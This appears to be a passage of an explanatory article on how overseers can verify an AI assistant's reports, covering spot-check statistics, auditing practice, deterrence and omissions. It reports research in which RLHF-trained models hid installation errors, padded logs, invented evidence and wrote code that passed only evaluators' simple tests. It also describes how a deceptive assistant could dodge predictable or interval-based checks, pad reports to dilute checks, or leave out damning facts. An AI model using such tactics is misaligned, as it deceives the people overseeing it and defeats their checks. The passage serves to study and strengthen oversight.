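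If the debate continues through *d* rounds with a sensitivity of at most *ρ* in each, it exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1/64. Repeating the debate 191 times would raise the chance of exposure to at least 95%, and a person would judge at most one small claim each time. If every claim split into 99 smaller ones in each round, checking all the claims left after three rounds would take 970,299 judgments.

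Unlike prover-estimator debate, this method has a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that can learn about human judgment only by asking for individual answers can need substantially fewer than *ρᵈ* judgments. Sensitive arguments therefore take many judgments to check, even with an honest opponent. Mathematical proofs are an extreme case, because every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such proofs with a computer program and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

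### Without an opponent

Most overseers have no opposing system to help them. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked what an overseer can verify with only one untrusted system. The system reports a result that depends on many answers from a trusted source, such as a database or a human expert, and the overseer wants to consult that source as little as possible.

They found that a few checks are enough if the result is *robust*, meaning it stays the same even if up to a share *ε* of the answers is wrong. A false result then requires many false answers, so random checks are likely to find one. The number of checks grows in proportion to 1/*ε*, not to the total number of answers. The overseer can let the untrusted system supply the record of answers but must ask the trusted source the sampled questions. Chen and colleagues argue that results based on human judgment should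 be robust anyway, because people make mistakes, and suggest making them robust by asking several people the same question.

With a different method, the overseer needs only one value from the trusted source, if that source is a low-degree polynomial (a type of mathematical function). Any database can be converted into this form, but a single value of the polynomial may depend on every entry, so someone the overseer trusts would first have to process the whole database.

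Without robustness or such structure, there may be no shortcut. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on every answer being correct, the overseer would have to check them all. In the supplier's file, misreading a few delivery records would barely change the share of orders that arrived on time, so an overseer can test that figure with a sample. But a claim that nothing in the file casts doubt on the brakes depends on every page, because a single letter raising such doubt would make it false.

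## How many random checks does it take to trust the whole?

A manager can test an AI assistant by checking a sample of its claims, just as a sample of delivery records can test the claim that 96% of orders arrived on time. Suppose an assistant has written several hundred summaries for the manager's department, containing thousands of claims. The manager draws some at random, checks each fully against its source and finds no errors. How much this reveals about the remaining claims depends mainly on the size of the sample.

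Let *p* be the share of all the claims that are false. One random claim is true with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random claims are all true with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The manager can rule out an error rate of *p* or more, with 95% confidence, if such a rate would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time. This requires

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For an error rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the manager needs 59 clean checks. For 1%, it gives 298.1, so the manager needs 299. The number needed is about 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The total number of claims doesn't appear in the formula, so 59 checks give the same assurance for 5,000 claims as for 5 million.

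The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If 5% of the claims were false, 59 random checks would find no errors slightly less than one time in 20. This is different from a 95% probability that the error rate is below 5%, because that probability also depends on what the manager had reason to believe before checking.

The figure of 59 holds only if the manager finds no errors. A plan that tolerates one error needs 93 checks, and the manager must choose it in advance. Someone who starts with 59 checks and continues to 93 only after finding an error will accept a stream with 5% false claims about 7.5% of the time, because the stream has two chances to pass.

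The manager must also draw the claims separately from the whole stream. It would be quicker to pick six summaries and check ten claims in each, but errors may cluster, for instance when the assistant misreads one file. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the usual correction, which divides the sample size by

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*,

where *b* is the number of claims from each summary and *ρ* measures how alike claims in the same summary are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). If *ρ* were 0.2, *D* would be 2.8, and the 60 checks would be worth only about 21 separate ones.

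### Checkers who miss errors

People sometimes check a false claim against its source and still pass it. If a checker catches a share *c* of the false claims they examine, each check exposes an error with probability *cp* instead of *p*. This is a simple case of the bound behind the guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. The number of clean checks needed becomes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *cp*).

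| Share of examined false claims caught | Clean checks for an error rate below 5% | Clean checks for an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 |
| 90% | 66 | 332 |
| 60% | 99 | 498 |

A catch rate of 60% is plausible. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters were about 61% accurate on the difficult sentences that the AI had misjudged.

Extra checks compensate for a careless checker only if the checker's catch rate applies to the errors in this particular stream. A checker might catch every wrong date but no wrong legal conclusions. If all the assistant's errors are legal ones, 99 clean checks are no evidence that those errors are rare. According to the paper, a success rate averaged over people or tasks is not enough for its guarantee, which must also hold against an assistant that gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check. The paper does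 not measure how reliably people carry out such checks.

False alarms matter too. If a checker wrongly faults one true claim in 100, then 99 checks of an error-free stream will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Veterinary epidemiologists have the same problem when they test samples of animals to show that a herd or a country is free of an infection. According to Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, they usually assume that false alarms do no lasting harm because someone investigates every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. An overseer can likewise recheck each apparent error before rejecting the assistant's work.

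### One report instead of a stream

Often the overseer has just one report and wants to know whether it contains any false claims at all. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, analyse this case. If a report has *n* claims, of which *f* are false, and the overseer checks *b* of them at random, the report passes with probability

*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. The formula divides the number of samples without a false claim by the number of all possible samples.

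Suppose a report has 40 claims, two of them false, and the overseer checks five at random. The probability of missing the first false claim is 35/40. If it is missed, the probability of missing the second is 34/39, because 34 of the remaining 39 claims are unchecked. Multiplying these gives 0.763, so the flawed report passes about three times in four.

The next table applies the formula to show how many claims a perfect checker must examine for a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim.

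| False claims in the report | Report of 40 claims | Report of 80 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 76 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 4 | 21 | 42 |
| 8 | 12 | 24 |

If only one claim is false, the chance of finding it equals the share of claims the overseer checks, so a 95% chance requires checking 76 of the 80. The 59 checks that would be enough to trust an entire stream would miss a lone false claim in this report 26% of the time. These results are consistent because one false claim in 80 is an error rate of only 1.25%. It takes much less work to show by random checks that false claims are uncommon than to show that there are none. If a single false claim about the brakes could reverse the decision on the supplier, the manager should check that claim directly.

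An imperfect checker makes the odds worse. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the corresponding formula for screening a shipment of animals with a fallible test. By that formula, a checker who catches 60% of the false claims they check would pass the report of 40 claims with probability 0.855 instead of 0.763. Even if the same person checked every claim in the longer report, they would miss a lone false claim 40% of the time.

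*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives an example in which random checks take more work than a complete review. An organiser checks whether a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, drawing one at random each time and carrying out each check correctly with probability 0.9. To limit the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%, the organiser needs the schedule to pass more than 300 checks, partly because independent draws often repeat a requirement. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and catch a single fault 99% of the time, provided that missing it once did not make missing it again more likely.

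### What a pass is worth

The chance that a flawed report passes is not the chance that a passing report is flawed. Bańka and Chudziak therefore define the *predictive value of a pass*, the probability that a report is sound given that the overseer found no errors in the sample. Let *r* be the probability that the report was sound before any checks, and suppose that an unsound report would have *f* false claims. By Bayes' rule, the predictive value is

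*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*).

If the manager initially gives the 40-claim report a 50% chance of being sound, five clean checks raise that probability only to 57%. A manager who starts at 90% moves to 92%, and nearly all of that confidence comes from the assistant's past record or whatever else justified the 90%.

Longer reports weaken the evidence further. The figures below assume five checks, a 50% initial chance that the report is flawed, and two false claims in every flawed report.

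| Claims in the report | Flawed reports that pass | All reports that pass | Passing reports that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 61% | 82% |
| 20 | 55% | 78% | 64% |
| 40 | 76% | 88% | 57% |
| 80 | 88% | 94% | 53% |

Bańka and Chudziak call this effect *evidentiary dilution*. Adding true claims to a flawed report makes any one check less likely to land on a false claim, so the report is more likely to pass and a pass is less informative. An organisation that tracked only its pass rate would see it rise from 61% to 94% and might conclude that its reports were improving.

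A summary of the supplier's file could grow longer, without anyone intending to mislead, by listing correct warehouse addresses and dates of routine meetings. A deceptive assistant could add the same details on purpose.

To keep the predictive value constant, the overseer has to check more claims as the report grows. Suppose a report is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and an unsound one contains two false claims. A predictive value of at least 80% then requires checking 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80, and at least 90% requires checking 7 and 53. Accepting a report is worthwhile only when the predictive value is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the benefit of accepting a sound report and *L* is the loss from accepting an unsound one. If the loss is four times as large as the benefit, the predictive value must be at least 80%.

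Bańka and Chudziak tested the model by assembling reports from claims in two public fact-checking datasets, FEVEROUS and FEVER. They built 1,000 sound and 1,000 flawed reports for each setting, ran 20 random spot checks on each report, and used the datasets' labels to simulate a checker who makes no mistakes. The results closely matched the formulas, which was almost guaranteed because the simulation followed the same rules as the model. The match confirms the arithmetic but does not show how errors occur in real AI reports. Real claims also differ in importance, and one misreading can produce several false claims.

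Longer reports may also contain more errors. When Bańka and Chudziak made 20% of the claims in every flawed report false, the predictive value of five clean checks fell only from 82% for 10-claim reports to 76% for 80-claim reports. Dilution is therefore worst for an assistant that is nearly always right, whose long reports contain one or two errors.

Before testing any animals, epidemiologists choose the lowest infection rate that their survey should detect, called the *design prevalence*. "Free from infection" then means that the survey would probably have detected infection at or above that rate. Meletis and colleagues note that being certain no animal is infected would require a perfect test on every animal. An overseer can likewise decide how many false claims would matter before spot-checking a report, then describe a clean check as evidence that the report contains fewer than that,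 not as proof that it is correct.

### Rare errors and stated confidence

Some assistants attach a confidence level to each claim. An overseer can rely on these levels to reduce checking only if the assistant is *calibrated*, meaning that about 99% of the claims it makes with 99% confidence are true. Testing calibration also takes checks, and Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that this testing becomes harder as errors become rarer.

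Suppose an assistant is always 99% confident. If it is calibrated, 100 random checks will find no errors 37% of the time. If it is right only 98% of the time, it makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies, yet 100 checks will still find none 13% of the time. Finding no errors therefore does little to distinguish the two cases. In general, Wang shows that when the number of checks multiplied by the error rate is well below 1, no method can reliably detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, the overseer must check at least on the order of 100 claims.

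Measuring the average gap across all confidence levels is harder still. For an error rate *ε* and *m* checked answers, the smallest achievable error in the estimate is roughly proportional to (*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3), where *L* limits how sharply the gap can change between nearby confidence levels. Halving the error of the estimate therefore takes eight times as many checks. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions, Wang puts this minimum error at about 2.8 percentage points for a model that gets 16% of the questions wrong, while the minimum for comparing models' accuracy is 0.6 points. The result assumes that the gap changes gradually with confidence, and the upper and lower bounds in the proof differ by a logarithmic factor. Letting the tester choose which confidence levels to examine reduces the number of checks needed.

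More output from the assistant cannot replace these checks, because an assistant could give the same answers with the same confidence whether it was well calibrated or badly overconfident. Any method that never compares answers with the truth must therefore give the same result in both cases. Wang's theorem concerns this worst case and does not imply that confidence levels are useless in practice. In the tests on MMLU, models were generally more accurate when they were more confident.

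### How financial auditors sample

Auditors have long had to judge thousands of transactions by checking a few dozen. *AS 2315*, the current sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, starts from the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error an account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. The auditor then examines in full any item too risky to leave to sampling, such as an invoice so large that an error in it alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement.

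The auditor may sort the remaining items into similar groups, for instance by value, and take a sample from each. This *stratification* can reduce the total number of checks. The standard also permits the auditor to draw items with probability proportional to their value, so that a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be drawn as a $1,000 one. Every item must still have some chance of selection.

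Auditors project the errors they find in a sample onto the whole group. If a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 contains $3,000 in overstatements, the auditor can multiply by 20 and project $60,000 for the group. The auditor then adds any errors from the items examined in full and compares the total with the tolerable misstatement. A total close to that limit is a warning, because the true error could be higher than the projection.

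The PCAOB gives an example that matches the formula for clean checks. It concerns tests of whether staff followed a procedure, such as approving every payment. If the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no failures in 60 items, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low. Two or more failures may make that risk too high.

An auditor needs fewer checks when other safeguards have already reduced the risk. In the standard's rough model, the overall risk of missing a serious error is the product of four risks: that the error arises, that the company's own controls miss it, that the auditor's other tests miss it, and that the sample misses it. Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5% and assumes that an error is certain to arise. If controls would miss it half the time and other tests would miss it 30% of the time, the auditor can accept a sample that would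 miss it with probability 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. Using 0.33 instead of 0.05 in the formula for clean checks would cut the number needed for a 5% error rate from 59 to 22.

The saving is real only if the safeguards fail independently. If a second AI reviewer tends to miss the same errors as a human checker, multiplying their failure rates makes the result look safer than it is.

The manager could apply the auditors' approach when there is time to check only ten of a summary's 40 claims. Suppose four of the claims, on matters such as safety and penalties, could each reverse the decision. The manager checks all four, then draws six more at random from the remaining 36. The manager is then certain to check any false claim among the four, whereas ten random checks would include a given one only 25% of the time. But if the only false claim is among the other 36, the chance of checking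 it drops from 25% to 17%.

Auditors also distinguish the risk that the sample is unrepresentative from the risk that the check fails. According to the standard, an auditor who examines every item may still overlook an error or use the wrong test. For example, an auditor who samples recorded entries cannot find one that nobody recorded, just as an overseer who samples the claims in a report cannot find what the report omits. The overseer will also miss a bad inference if the list of claims includes the facts but not the conclusion.

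The kind of error found in the sample also matters. Under the PCAOB's standard, discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a wider investigation than discovering a mistake. An overseer who finds an invented inspection has more reason to distrust the rest of the report than one who finds a mistyped date, even though each counts as one false claim.

### Draws the assistant cannot foresee

Every probability in this section comes from the random draw, so it holds even if the assistant is dishonest. Five random checks will miss both false claims in the 40-claim report with probability 0.763, wherever the assistant puts them. But if the manager always checks the first five claims, a deceptive assistant can make those five true and pass every time.

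Even a partly random pattern can help such an assistant. Suppose the manager checks every eighth claim, starting from a random point among the first eight. This method, which auditors may use, also gives five checks. An assistant that knows the interval can place its two false claims eight apart, so that only one of the eight starting points exposes them. The report then passes with probability 0.875. The pattern would do no harm with honest mistakes, because their positions are unrelated to the interval.

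The manager should randomly select the claims to check only after receiving the final report. An assistant that knew the selection earlier could correct just those claims and leave the others false. For the same reason, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* keeps the claim under review and the records fixed during the exchange. In its scheduling example, the organiser writes the complete list of requirements before the exchange begins. If the assistant supplied the list, it could leave out the requirement that the schedule violates. The organiser also checks the records the assistant cites against the originals.

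A corrected report needs a new random sample, and each resubmission gives a bad report another chance to pass. If each review passes a bad report 5% of the time and the assistant can submit ten equally bad versions, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. To keep the total risk at 5%, the manager could limit the risk to 0.5% per attempt. For a report with a 5% error rate, that raises the number of checks that must all come back clean from 59 to 104.

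Random checks may also discourage false claims, but none of these figures relies on that effect. The overseer can still check suspicious claims that chance did not select. The paper shows how to combine the two kinds of check by giving each round a fixed probability of being random. If that probability is one half and the checker is perfect, 119 clean checks support an error rate below 5%, even if the checks based on suspicion never land on a false claim.

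## What happens when the assistant learns what the overseer can see?

The probability calculations for random checks hold whatever the assistant does, because it cannot know which claims will be checked. Most real checking is more predictable, because people read the first page, open familiar sources and run the simplest tests. If developers then train an assistant on these people's approval, training favours whatever looks good in the parts they examine.

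Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The usual theory of RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything that happened and tend to prefer the better of two outcomes. In their model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, such as a log file, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the work by its average value under that belief. As Lang explains in a blog post about the paper, training then rewards the assistant for making the evaluator believe that something good happened, whether or not it did.

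### Hiding failures and advertising successes

Let *T* be the average true value of an assistant's work and *A* its average value in the evaluator's eyes. Let *O* be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the work, and *U* the average amount by which they underrate it. Then

*A* − *T* = *O* − *U*.

Suppose training produces the behaviour with the highest possible *A*, and this is not the behaviour with the highest possible *T*. Compared with the truly best behaviour, the trained one has a higher *A* and a lower *T*, so *A* − *T* is larger. Either *O* must have risen or *U* must have fallen. Lang and colleagues name the two failures:

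- *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overrates the work more, and the work looks better as a result. Hiding a bad outcome is the typical case.
- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underrates the work less, but the work itself gets worse. For example, a child told to vacuum the house might clean only the rooms their parents are in.

The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluator and does not imply intent.

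In one example, an assistant has to install CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips. It can install CUDA with normal logging, install it with error messages switched off, or skip the installation. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure.

Some made-up values show what training would favour. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 10 points, skipping is worth 0, and a visible failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Let *h* be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't show what happened.

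| Action | True average value | Value in the evaluator's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Install with normal logging | 3 | 3 |
| Install with errors hidden | 2 | 5 − 3*h* |
| Skip | 0 | −6*h* |

Hiding errors looks better to the evaluator than normal logging whenever *h* is below 2/3. An evaluator who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean hidden errors or no errors values hiding at 3.5 points, although it is worth only 2. Training on that evaluator's ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. Similarly, if the manager takes a summary's silence about safety to mean that nothing is wrong, training on the manager's approval rewards leaving out the inspector's letter about the brakes.

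More suspicion would solve the problem in this example but cause a different problem in another, where the assistant installs NumPy, a mathematics library. A successful installation normally produces no message. An evaluator who suspects that the assistant skipped the installation will give a higher rating to a long log proving that it didn't, even though they dislike reading long logs, so the assistant learns to clutter the log. An assistant that padded its summaries for the same reason would also make spot checks less informative.

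Lang and colleagues simulated both examples with an artificial evaluator, and the assistant's behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. They then gave the training method a correct model of what the evaluator saw and believed. Ordinary training had missed the best behaviour in all four settings. With the correct model, the assistant learned it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, it still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same with error messages on or off, so no amount of feedback can reveal how much the evaluator values one option over the other. In practice, developers would also have to find out what evaluators believe, which can differ from person to person.

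### Three minutes with the source

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that training raised people's approval but barely changed correctness. It also measured how well people could judge the answers. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes with a question, two possible answers, the model's argument for one of them and the whole passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

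The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, programs that score answers during training. One had learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other from human judgments of arguments in this kind of reading task. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before training | After | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After |
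|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance even though they had the passage in front of them. Three minutes with the source gave them little protection, but this doesn't show that access to it is useless. No group had longer, so the experiment cannot show how much time would have been enough. Reduced effort does not explain the result, since readers used the full three minutes before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

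After training, the reading model contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers, and it invented more convincing evidence. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer.

The programming task shows more directly how a model can learn to exploit the way evaluators check its work. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. After training, the model wrote faulty programs that passed all three to five tests an evaluator tried, while the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The trained model's faulty programs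 were also harder to read, which made evaluators depend more on their tests.

### The story missing from training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for these experiments and reran part of the reading task. They found that the reward models had never seen the stories during training, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The code also cut the stories shown to the model itself so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. In their reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

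Chandna and colleagues then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the general reward model the full stories. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened and missing stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The original researchers defended the design in a reply published with the critique on the forum LessWrong. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and they noted that popular training software often shortens inputs.

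The reading result is therefore best treated as a case of training without access to primary evidence, followed by a test on people who had three minutes with that evidence. It is weak evidence about training where the scorer can check answers against the source. The rerun suggests that providing the source during training can make a large difference, but it changed both what the model saw and what the scorer saw, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

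Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model. They found that the original code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much the experiment shows about the strength of that incentive in normal training.

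### When does a random check deter?

If checks influence an assistant's behaviour, they might also make it more honest. Suppose a lie that passes brings a gain of *g* and a lie that the overseer catches brings a loss of *L*, both compared with an honest report. If the overseer catches the lie with probability *d*, its average payoff is

(1 − *d*)*g* − *dL*.

This is negative, and so lying does not pay, when

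*d* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, the overseer must catch a lie more than 10% of the time. If *L* were equal to *g*, the overseer would have to catch it more than 50% of the time. If the assistant only gave up the gain when caught, *L* would be zero, and even certain detection would only remove the benefit of lying.

The condition depends on the chance of catching a lie, which requires both checking the claim and noticing that it is false. If a 40-claim report contains one lie, a perfect checker who checks five claims at random catches it 12.5% of the time, which is enough to deter when the threshold is 10%. A checker who notices only 60% of the lies they examine catches it 7.5% of the time, which is too low. In an 80-claim report, even the perfect checker's chance is only 6.25%. Five checks can therefore be enough to deter a lie in a short report, but they are far too few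 to show that the report contains no lies.

False accusations weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If the overseer punishes an honest report with probability *a*, the honest assistant loses *aL* on average, and the condition becomes *d* > (*g* + *aL*) / (*g* + *L*). With the same gain and loss, a 5% rate of false accusations raises the threshold from 10% to 14.5%.

### Village roads and factory smoke

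Two large field experiments tested whether the threat of checks changes people's behaviour. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting.

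To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug ten core samples at random points in each road and estimated the quantity of materials. Surveyors collected local prices and wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost with the village's reported spending. The audits reduced missing expenditure by about eight percentage points. Olken found that this reduction more than justified the cost of the audits, but almost 20% of spending was still missing in the audited villages.

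Even an audit that was certain to happen could miss theft. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which did not prove that anyone had stolen. Prosecutions were rare, and officials found to have stolen were more likely to have to return the money in public, so shame was much of what they stood to lose. Audited projects also gave more jobs to officials' relatives, which suggests that some officials switched to a form of corruption that the audits did less to discourage.

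In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested checks on the people who write the reports. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

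The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
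- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The share of readings that falsely showed a plant within pollution limits fell by 80%. Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly among the worst polluters, presumably because plants expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports.

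By the formula above, a 20% chance of detection deters a single false reading only if the penalty for being caught is more than four times the gain from lying. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show whether the repeated readings alone would have worked. They argue that the parts supported one another. For example, plants that could still choose their auditors would have kept rewarding lenient ones.

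Some auditing firms worked under the old and new systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully under the new one. For an overseer, this suggests that honest work under close checking is weak evidence of honest work elsewhere.

### Penalties that reach an AI system

The village officials and auditors knew about the checks and had something to lose, but the assistant may lose nothing if a manager catches a false claim and throws the summary away. Getting caught can affect its behaviour only if developers use the result in training, or if the system anticipates a consequence such as retraining or replacement and acts to avoid it.

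In training, the deterrence formula shows which behaviour earns more reward on average. Suppose a false claim earns 1 point more than an honest one if it passes and 9 points less if the overseer catches it, and the overseer catches one in 100. On average, a false claim earns 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90 points more, so training reinforces false claims. Raising the penalty to 200 points would change the average to −1.01. But a system that can't anticipate penalties, as a person can, learns only from those it receives, and there is a 37% chance that the overseer would catch none of the first 100 false claims. Training would then have reinforced all of them.

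Predictable checks can teach a system to be accurate only about what is checked, as when the trained programming model passed its evaluators' simple tests. If the manager always opens the pages that a summary cites, training on the manager's verdicts rewards accuracy about those pages much more than accuracy about the rest of the file. Choosing which claims to check at random removes that pattern. But if the overseer penalises false claims and never looks for omissions, leaving out the inspector's letter is a safer way to win approval than lying about it. The extra jobs for officials' relatives may have been a similar shift.

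Together, the field and training experiments support the idea that checks change behaviour. They do not show how frequent checks must be to make an AI system more honest, because the field experiments involved people and the training experiments did not vary the frequency of random checks.

### Cheaper checks and vaguer reports

An assistant that expects to be checked might make fewer claims that anyone can check. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) model a sender, such as a government, that addresses a large audience. The sender decides in advance how informative its messages will be. Its verifiable claims must be true, but it can add labels that nobody can verify. Each audience member can learn the truth with some effort. Lukyanov and Safaryan conclude that when checking becomes easier, the sender's best policy is to reveal less, because bold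 claims attract scrutiny.

In the supplier's summary, "96% of orders arrived on time" might become "delivery performance was broadly satisfactory". A single lookup could refute the first statement but not the second.

This prediction depends on the details of the model. If the sender can only present hard evidence or stay silent, easier checking may make its messages either more or less informative. Lukyanov and Safaryan also cite a 2023 model by Matysková and Montes in which a sender facing a single receiver may reveal more so that the receiver has less reason to investigate. A manager reading one assistant's report is closer to this single-receiver case.

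The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's own formula for the value of checking, in which someone who thinks a statement has probability *μ* of being true gains *μ*(1 − *μ*) by finding out. The gain is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.09 at 90%, so a message that leaves people unsure gives them more reason to check, not less. The prediction is therefore worth testing but has not been established.

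An overseer can guard against vagueness without knowing which model is right. Before the assistant writes its report, the manager can require a figure, a date and a page number for each point that could change the decision, and count the check as failed if any of these is missing.

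## How can the reader of a summary find what was left out?

Requiring a figure and a page number helps only with points the manager has thought of. A summary can meet these requirements, pass a check of every sentence and still mislead because of what it leaves out.

Suppose the supplier's file contains a safety inspector's report with eleven findings. Ten are reassuring, such as that the fire exits were clear and the drivers held valid licences. The eleventh is that the brakes failed on four of the twelve lorries the inspector tested. An assistant's summary lists only the ten reassuring findings. The manager checks each sentence of the summary against the report and finds all ten true.

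More checks of this kind won't reveal the omission, because the summary contains no false claims. Counting the findings wouldn't alarm the manager much either, because the summary includes ten of the eleven, or 91%. To learn about the brakes, the manager has to go through the inspector's report and check whether each finding appears in the summary.

### Two directions of testing

Financial auditors treat these two comparisons as separate tests. The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, distinguishes a company's claim that its recorded transactions occurred from its claim that its accounts include every transaction they should. An auditor can test the first claim by picking an entry in the accounts and looking for the invoice behind it.

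To test the second claim, the auditor must start from a source that would include any missing items. The PCAOB's sampling standard gives two examples. An auditor who suspects that a company left sales out of its accounts can sample shipping documents and look for each shipment in the sales records. An auditor who suspects unrecorded debts can sample later payments, since a payment may reveal a purchase that nobody entered.

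| | From report to source | From source to report |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A claim in the summary | A passage or topic that the assistant did not choose |
| What the overseer looks for | Evidence that supports the claim | A sentence in the summary that covers the passage or topic |
| Faults it finds | Inventions and distortions | Omissions |
| Faults it misses | Omissions | Inventions |

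The second test works only if the assistant has no control over the starting point. If the manager asks the assistant for the file's main points and compares them with the summary, the two will probably match, because the same assistant chose both. The manager can instead start from random excerpts of the file or from an independent list of what the summary should cover.

Reading random excerpts is a good way to find omissions that affect much of the source. If 30 of the file's 200 pages contain signs of brake trouble, ten random pages will include at least one of them 81% of the time. If the only sign is the letter on page 143, ten random pages will include it 5% of the time.

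A reader can find some omissions by listing the topics a summary should cover before opening it. A manager who writes down "safety, penalties, price changes, disputes" will notice if the summary doesn't mention safety, and can then search the file for it. But a list covers only what its writer expected. If the file contains evidence of fraud and fraud isn't on the list, reading pages at random is more likely to reveal it.

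### Checking half of a summary

Researchers who grade summaries for accuracy usually start with the summary and check its claims against the source. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether graders could save time by checking only part of a summary. The researchers divided 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles into short units, often single clauses, and three people judged whether the source supported each unit. The researchers then recalculated the scores from a random half of the units.

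The half-scores ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as the full scores, with a Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.89. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, so if there are no ties, the two sets of scores agreed on 89% to 95% of pairs. However, the spread between graders was 30–40% larger with half-scores. Krishna and colleagues tested systems that made many errors, and they warn that checking half may be less useful for summaries with very few.

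These scores measure only whether the summary's statements are true to the source. The summary of the inspector's report would still get full marks if any half of its sentences were removed.

The researchers also tried highlighting the source sentences that best matched each unit. Graders caught planted errors about equally well with and without the highlights, and three of the five graders who answered a questionnaire said the highlights were no substitute for reading the whole source. Such highlights are chosen to match the summary's claims, as was the 11% of the source that Kumar and colleagues gave their AI judge, so they rarely include anything the summary omits.

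### Sampling the discarded documents

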